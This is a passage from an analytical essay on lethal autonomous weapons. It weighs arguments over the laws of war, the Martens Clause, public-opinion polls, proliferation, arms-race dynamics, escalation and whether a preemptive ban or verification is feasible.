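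Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation on a battlefield, and that the legal standard is the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". This objection is persuasive for attacks in a city but weak for attacks in a valley. Long-range cruise missiles also leave a gap between the decision to fire and the impact, but whoever fires one at least knows where it is going.

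### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, which a machine does not feel. A machine also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. In a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. In outline, it works like this:

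1. The robot proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions based on the laws of war. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It checks whether the orders for the mission call for attacking this target. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
4. It estimates the civilian harm and looks for a weapon and firing position that would keep the harm acceptable. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

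The robot does not shoot unless every check passes. This design is sensible, but it depends on accurate sensor data. If the detector classifies the farmer as a gunman, the governor will correctly apply the rules about gunmen and the farmer will die. Arkin answers that the machine need only be better than soldiers, not perfect, and he has supported a moratorium until machines reach that standard.

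Human Rights Watch replies that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Most people feel compassion and are reluctant to kill, so they sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that emotions also led to atrocities in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. They also describe two errors that did not involve cruelty. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly indicated that it was climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

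These cases show that having a person in charge doesn't guarantee distinction, but they are weaker evidence that a machine should decide alone. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct information from a machine, so the case supports better machine advice, of the kind Asaro suggests, as much as it supports removing the people.

Settling the matter would require error rates for soldiers and machines in the same conditions, including encounters with people who are surrendering, wounded or merely carrying tools. Human Rights Watch argues mostly from what machines lack, and Schmitt and Thurnher from what sensors might do. According to reports summarised in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), AI-enabled target selection let the US hit an unprecedented number of targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and there were civilian casualties. These reports do not provide an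 error rate for an autonomous weapon.

### Does existing law already forbid the bad uses?

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College when they wrote the article, mainly argue that critics confuse an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. This argument doesn't depend on machines outperforming soldiers. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire at a city lawfully, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, as long as it stays in that area. If the same weapon were designed to attack people in cities, it would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

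Opponents of a ban rely most on the duty to take precautions. Under this duty, a commander must use a human-controlled weapon if it would do less harm to civilians, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. Their best argument against a ban is that when the autonomous weapon would do less harm but a treaty has removed it, the commander may lawfully use the more harmful weapon, and more civilians may die.

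This refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal, but it's less convincing as a reason not to have a treaty. The existing rules depend on what is "reasonable" and "feasible", and a commander who wants to attack is the first to apply them. Each state also reviews its own weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that these reviews cover a weapon's intended use and generally leave out proportionality, and they doubt that the reviews will restrict autonomous weapons as a class. A rule against targeting people, or a limit on how long a weapon may search, would be less open to dispute. Armies could have used landmines lawfully in empty deserts too, but most states banned anti-personnel mines because of where they ended up.

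In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no such weapon had moved beyond the design stage, an argument that no longer holds.

### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause takes its name from Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. The modern version, in Additional Protocol I, applies "in cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". In those cases, civilians and combatants keep the protection of principles of international law that come from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW also refers to the clause.

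In 2018 Human Rights Watch used it to argue for a preemptive ban:

1. If no treaty deals specifically with a weapon, states must judge it by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
2. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
3. These weapons violate the principles of humanity, because they lack compassion and judgement and cannot respect human dignity.
4. They also offend the public conscience, as polls, experts and governments show.
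5. So states should prohibit their development, production and use.

Schmitt and Thurnher reject the second step, or at least its importance. They regard the Martens Clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and think treaties and custom now leave very few. Human Rights Watch says existing law covers autonomous weapons only in general terms. Its argument is stronger, because distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. If that were enough to count as coverage, the clause would hardly ever apply to a new weapon.

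The effect of the Martens Clause matters more than whether it applies, and that effect is disputed. On the narrowest reading, the clause only reminds states that customary law still binds them where treaties don't cover an issue. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the clause's references to humanity and public conscience redundant. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so a weapon that violates either is illegal even if no treaty bans it. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that courts and states should interpret unclear rules in line with humanity and public conscience.

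In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice had no doubt that the Martens Clause still applied and called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Campaigners often quote this, but the court did not hold that the clause outlaws nuclear weapons. It found that using them would generally violate humanitarian law, but could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The court had an obvious opportunity to say that the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, and its silence suggests that the clause cannot.

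States' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Critics called blinding lasers abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, but states still negotiated a treaty in 1995 to ban them. The United States has said that the Martens Clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, though it accepts that humanity and conscience are relevant to discussing the ethics. Even Human Rights Watch concludes by calling for a treaty.

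Cassese's reading therefore seems the most defensible, and it has some practical effect. For example, where the law sets no threshold for acceptable doubt, the clause would favour a strict one. The clause also gives states a reason to negotiate, but it does not specify how much they should prohibit, and Human Rights Watch's position on that has changed. In 2018 the organisation rejected rules that would merely confine the weapons to certain places. By 2025 it wanted a two-tier treaty much like the one the ICRC proposes.

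### Public conscience and the polls

Human Rights Watch admits that polls alone can't establish the public conscience, since answers depend on the question and respondents may give it little moral thought. Polls are still the most direct evidence of what ordinary people think.

The largest poll is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), conducted for the ban campaign. Of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Stop Killer Robots points to majorities against them in Russia (58%), the United Kingdom (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%). Moral objections were the most common in Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), where 66% said the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% worried about accountability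 and 42% worried about technical failure.

It is less clear how firm this opposition is. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment on a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than representative of the population. Some of them read, for example, that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violate the public conscience.

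Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found 55% of Americans opposed to the weapons, criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). By Horowitz's account, Carpenter thought that the experiment gave people only arguments in favour of the weapons and so could not measure their moral beliefs. Horowitz replied that he wanted to test how far the opposition went, and acknowledged leaving out any scenario in which the weapons performed worse. This omission is a real limitation, but opposition that gives way once the weapons look useful is hardly a "dictate" of public conscience.

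A 2025 Gallup poll found a similar shift. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it.

More recent American polls find strong support for human control. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, surveyed 2,200 adults in March. Three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 57% rejected letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill. In February, Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found 54% of 1,976 adults "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. But between 53%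 and 56% were very concerned about nearly everything on the list, including misinformation, so this result is weak evidence of particular concern about autonomous weapons.

The most awkward findings for the campaign come from the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. In January 2026, 9,000 people rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Belief in AI's benefits to society predicted the answers about four times as strongly as moral opposition to machines that kill. However, the question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would matter more for an offensive one.

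## Strategic arguments: the threshold for war, proliferation and arms races

Autonomous weapons could obey every rule of humanitarian law and still make the world more dangerous. Governments might start wars more readily, terrorists might get hold of the weapons, and rival armies might end up in fights that nobody ordered. Unlike claims about dignity, these are predictions that evidence can support or undermine. But most of the evidence so far concerns remotely piloted drones, and only some of it applies to autonomous weapons.

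### The threshold for war

Governments suffer politically when their soldiers die. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that machines can already replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which makes offensive war politically easier.

Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) sets out the theory behind this worry. War is costly, so two states in a dispute usually have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are disputing territory worth 100 to each, and that state A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war. If war would cost each side 20, A can expect to end up with 40 and B with 20, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 80. If new weapons cut A's costs to 5, A will hold out for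 at least 55, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks from 40 to 25. Some range remains as long as war costs anything, so lower costs do not cause war by themselves, but they do leave less room for misjudging the other side.

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to fight by asking 1,000 people to choose between attack plans whose features varied at random. Respondents were about 7 percentage points less likely to choose a plan that used ground troops than one that used drones. Civilian casualties and the chance of success mattered more. High rather than low civilian casualties made a plan 16 points less likely to be chosen, and a high rather than low chance of success made it 18 points more likely. Piloted aircraft were about as popular as drones in this experiment, so removing the pilot added little support. In another experiment, respondents wanted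 to try a non-violent option first, whatever the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones raise support for force, but probably not enough to make wars much more common.

Even this modest effect may be only partly due to the drones themselves. Leaders may choose drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for troops, so people who read about a drone strike may be reacting to the mission they imagine. When McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, support no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

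Surveys of Americans are weak evidence about autocracies, where leaders worry less about voters. Autocrats have a different reason to prefer machines to soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a coup.

Losing machines instead of people might also calm a crisis that has already begun. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a piloted Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven war games to test whether the absence of a pilot explains such differences. The 28 players, all with military experience, had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that it was a drone, and three that its crew of four had died. None of the drone teams recommended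 retaliatory strikes, and one army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a one in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that had lost crews. A survey experiment with 158 officers gave similar results. But Lin-Greenberg also found, in a separate game, that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft, so there may be more incidents even if each is milder.

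Shooting down an autonomous aircraft also destroys only a machine, so this result should hold in that case. It doesn't cover attacks by autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakenly killed the crew of a rival's aircraft, the rival would be in the same position as the teams that chose strikes.

The findings on public support apply less easily to autonomous weapons. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is already safe, so removing the pilot saves no more of the attacker's lives. Autonomy would lower the threshold mainly where remote control fails, for example if robots could replace infantry in a city where the enemy jams radio links. Walsh and Schulzke did not test autonomous drones, but predicted that the public would dislike them enough to cancel any political advantage. Later research makes that less certain. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy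 and Ozer, 2025) found that more autonomy barely changed Americans' trust in a weapon's reliability, but reduced the blame they placed on the operator for civilian deaths, which might make a botched strike less damaging politically. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support depended on the risk of hitting the wrong target, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

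Taken alone, the threshold argument would also apply to body armour and cruise missiles, which make war easier by keeping soldiers alive, yet few people want to ban them for that reason. Some uses of force, such as an intervention to stop a massacre, may even be worth making easier.

### Proliferation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomy removes the main limit on the size of an attack. A thousand piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots to strike at once, and the attacker has to recruit, train and trust them all. If the drones find their own targets, one person can launch a thousand of them, or a million, for little more than the price of the hardware. Russell therefore regards small autonomous weapons that target people as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could kill selectively, for example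 by attacking only men of fighting age.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows the limit Russell has in mind. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries, and President Zelensky said the operation involved as many operators as drones.

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They predicted that the weapons would then reach the black market and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". More than 3,000 researchers signed the letter, according to Sauer (2016) in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would presumably not cover missile defences.

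The prediction about cost has held up well for drones in general. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. Autonomy would add the cost of developing the software and of a processor to run it, but copying software costs almost nothing.

Armed groups have acquired drones too. In August 2025 a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in Colombia, killing at least 12 officers. The government blamed dissidents from the FARC guerrilla movement. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, has attacked soldiers with small drones. As far as anyone knows, people piloted these drones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that cheap armed drones spread quickly, but not yet the claim that autonomous ones do.

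A group that wants to hit one helicopter needs only one competent drone pilot. Autonomy would help a group most in an attack with thousands of drones, but the group would then also need thousands of explosive charges and somewhere to assemble and launch everything, which is difficult to hide from the police.

A treaty would not bind such groups, and a capable programmer could adapt commercial parts regardless of what states agreed. I think this objection is right about small attacks but much weaker for large ones.

 

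Kalashnikovs became common because states made tens of millions of them and then sold, gave away or lost many. A ban would discourage arms companies from perfecting and stockpiling small autonomous anti-personnel weapons. A determined group could still build a dozen, but it would be much harder to obtain the million that Stuart Russell describes.

### Why armies might drop human approval

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that weapons that need human approval would lose to weapons that don't. Combat is getting faster, and in some fights, especially in the air, there may soon be no time for a person to decide. The radio link to the operator is also an obvious target. Once one country can field weapons without human oversight, every other country has a powerful incentive to do the same.

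The prediction is easier to examine as a choice between two rivals, each deciding whether a person must approve every attack. In this table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, with A's ranking first:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 (equal speed, fewer accidents) | 1, 4 (B is faster) |
| A drops approval | 4, 1 (A is faster) | 2, 2 (equal speed, more accidents) |

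A does better by dropping approval whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could get both states to 3, but only if each can tell whether the other is cheating.

It is doubtful that a state does best by being the only one to drop human approval of attacks. Its army gains speed, but its weapons may also attack its own troops or start a war it doesn't want. If those risks outweigh the advantage of speed, each state will prefer to keep human approval as long as the other does, and a treaty only has to reassure each that the other will keep it.

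Restraint can benefit a country even when its rival shows none. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a war game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about avoiding collisions between uncrewed craft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China rejected or broke them. Giving up speed in combat would be a bigger sacrifice than adopting such protocols, so the result is only a partial answer to Sparrow.

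The war in Ukraine partly supports his point about radio links. Jamming has encouraged both armies to use drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of flight, but also drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control.

American programmes show that the rivalry is real. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset the size of China's forces. It reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon now also has an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither proves that the United States is dropping human approval, since "autonomous" in a programme's name may mean only that a drone can navigate by itself.

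### Escalation at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. Each army can test its own software, but not how it will interact with a rival's secret software. If the two sides' weapons face each other at close range, a false alarm on one side could draw fire from the other, and the exchange could spread before any commander understood it.

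Asaro compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. Prices recovered within the hour and the exchanges cancelled some of the trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

In a 2020 war game by the think tank RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This was one exploratory exercise, so it shows how escalation might happen but not how often.

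People also escalate by mistake, and a programmer could set a machine to hold its fire when in doubt, since it has no life of its own to protect. But an army that expects a swarm to attack within seconds may not want its machines to hold their fire.

The escalation argument is awkward for the two-tier approach because it applies most clearly to weapons the ICRC would regulate rather than prohibit, namely fast ones that attack ships, aircraft and other weapons. Even defensive systems can go badly wrong. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three allied airmen. If the aircraft had belonged to a nervous neutral country, the consequences might have been worse.

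### Acting early

Asaro wants states to set a norm by treaty before autonomous weapons become common. He argues that a clear norm would stop states from moving gradually towards full autonomy. It would also steer investment towards technology that helps people make better decisions, before companies and armies have built their plans around removing people from those decisions.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the usual precedent for a preemptive ban. It prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but allows lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. States can therefore prohibit one use of a technology without giving up the rest. But armies gave up little in this case, because blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon and there were plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

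The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons is a less encouraging precedent. States adopted it for five years and renewed it in 1907, but several major powers stayed out. Aircraft had become too useful, and the declaration did not prevent the bombing of cities in the First World War. Autonomous weapons seem closer to aircraft than to blinding lasers in their usefulness, at least when they attack tanks and ships.

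The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2012 that a ban would not work because autonomy develops gradually. An army first automates navigation, then target recognition, then the response to incoming missiles, and each step looks like a modest improvement on an existing weapon. The human supervisor has less to do after each step, but there is no obvious point at which a prohibition should start to apply. Anderson and Waxman also expected the least scrupulous states to ignore a ban, and feared that it would block weapons that might spare civilians. They preferred national policies and shared standards that would develop along with the technology.

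Asaro can reply that a gradual slide is a reason for states to draw a line early. The law often draws lines through gradual changes. Treaties set a minimum age for soldiers, for example, although people mature gradually. Gradual development makes the exact position of the line somewhat arbitrary, but that is a poor reason to have no line. Gradual development causes more trouble in the negotiations, because each year states have more weapons in service that they will want to exempt.

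### Checking compliance

Verification may be the hardest problem for any ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software requires a person's approval before firing. An army could show inspectors the version that requires approval and install the other one the next day. It would also refuse, with some reason, to show a rival its source code.

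The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armies would keep a secret record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and deposit a digital fingerprint of it that would not reveal its contents. If someone alleged a violation, investigators could check the record against the fingerprint, so the army could not rewrite the record later. The army could still falsify the record before depositing the fingerprint, or leave an attack out. The method would also detect misuse only after someone had died, whereas, judging by the table above, states need reassurance before a war.

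Some evidence of autonomy is harder to hide. If ten operators control a thousand drones that all strike within a minute, the operators cannot have properly approved each target. If a weapon has no radio or cable link, nobody can approve its targets after launch. A ban on targeting people would be easier to check in one respect, because a small explosive charge and training data full of human figures suggest that a weapon is meant for that purpose. Inspectors would need access to both.

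States have mostly complied with the ban on blinding lasers even though it has no inspection system, but this is only mildly reassuring because they had little reason to cheat. For a militarily valuable weapon, weak verification is a good argument for a narrower ban that states would want to follow anyway, but a weaker one for having no rule at all. Even a poorly verified rule can affect what companies sell, what allies will tolerate and what soldiers are willing to do.

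### Whether "preemptive" still fits

It is too late to ban all lethal autonomous weapons preemptively. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls autonomy in lethal weapons "a half-century-old reality". Older systems such as Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can in principle specify everything they will do, which is much harder with machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore proposes a separate legal definition for autonomous weapons that rely on modern AI. Even a ban on only these weapons is becoming harder to call preemptive, because a growing number of weapons in service already contain such software, though not necessarily to choose targets.

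The word "preemptive" fits best for weapons that select and attack people. South Korea's sentry gun shows that such weapons are not a new idea, but nobody has shown that they are in wide use. A ban could still come before wide use, provided it covers more than use. In February 2026, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* found that 49% of Americans supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment. A treaty that allowed research but banned deployment would leave armies with tested designs they could put into production as soon as a war began.

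A ban would still have value if it came after lethal autonomous weapons were in use. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after decades of use, and many destroyed their stockpiles. But by then the mines had killed or maimed a great many civilians, and several of the largest military powers never joined the ban.
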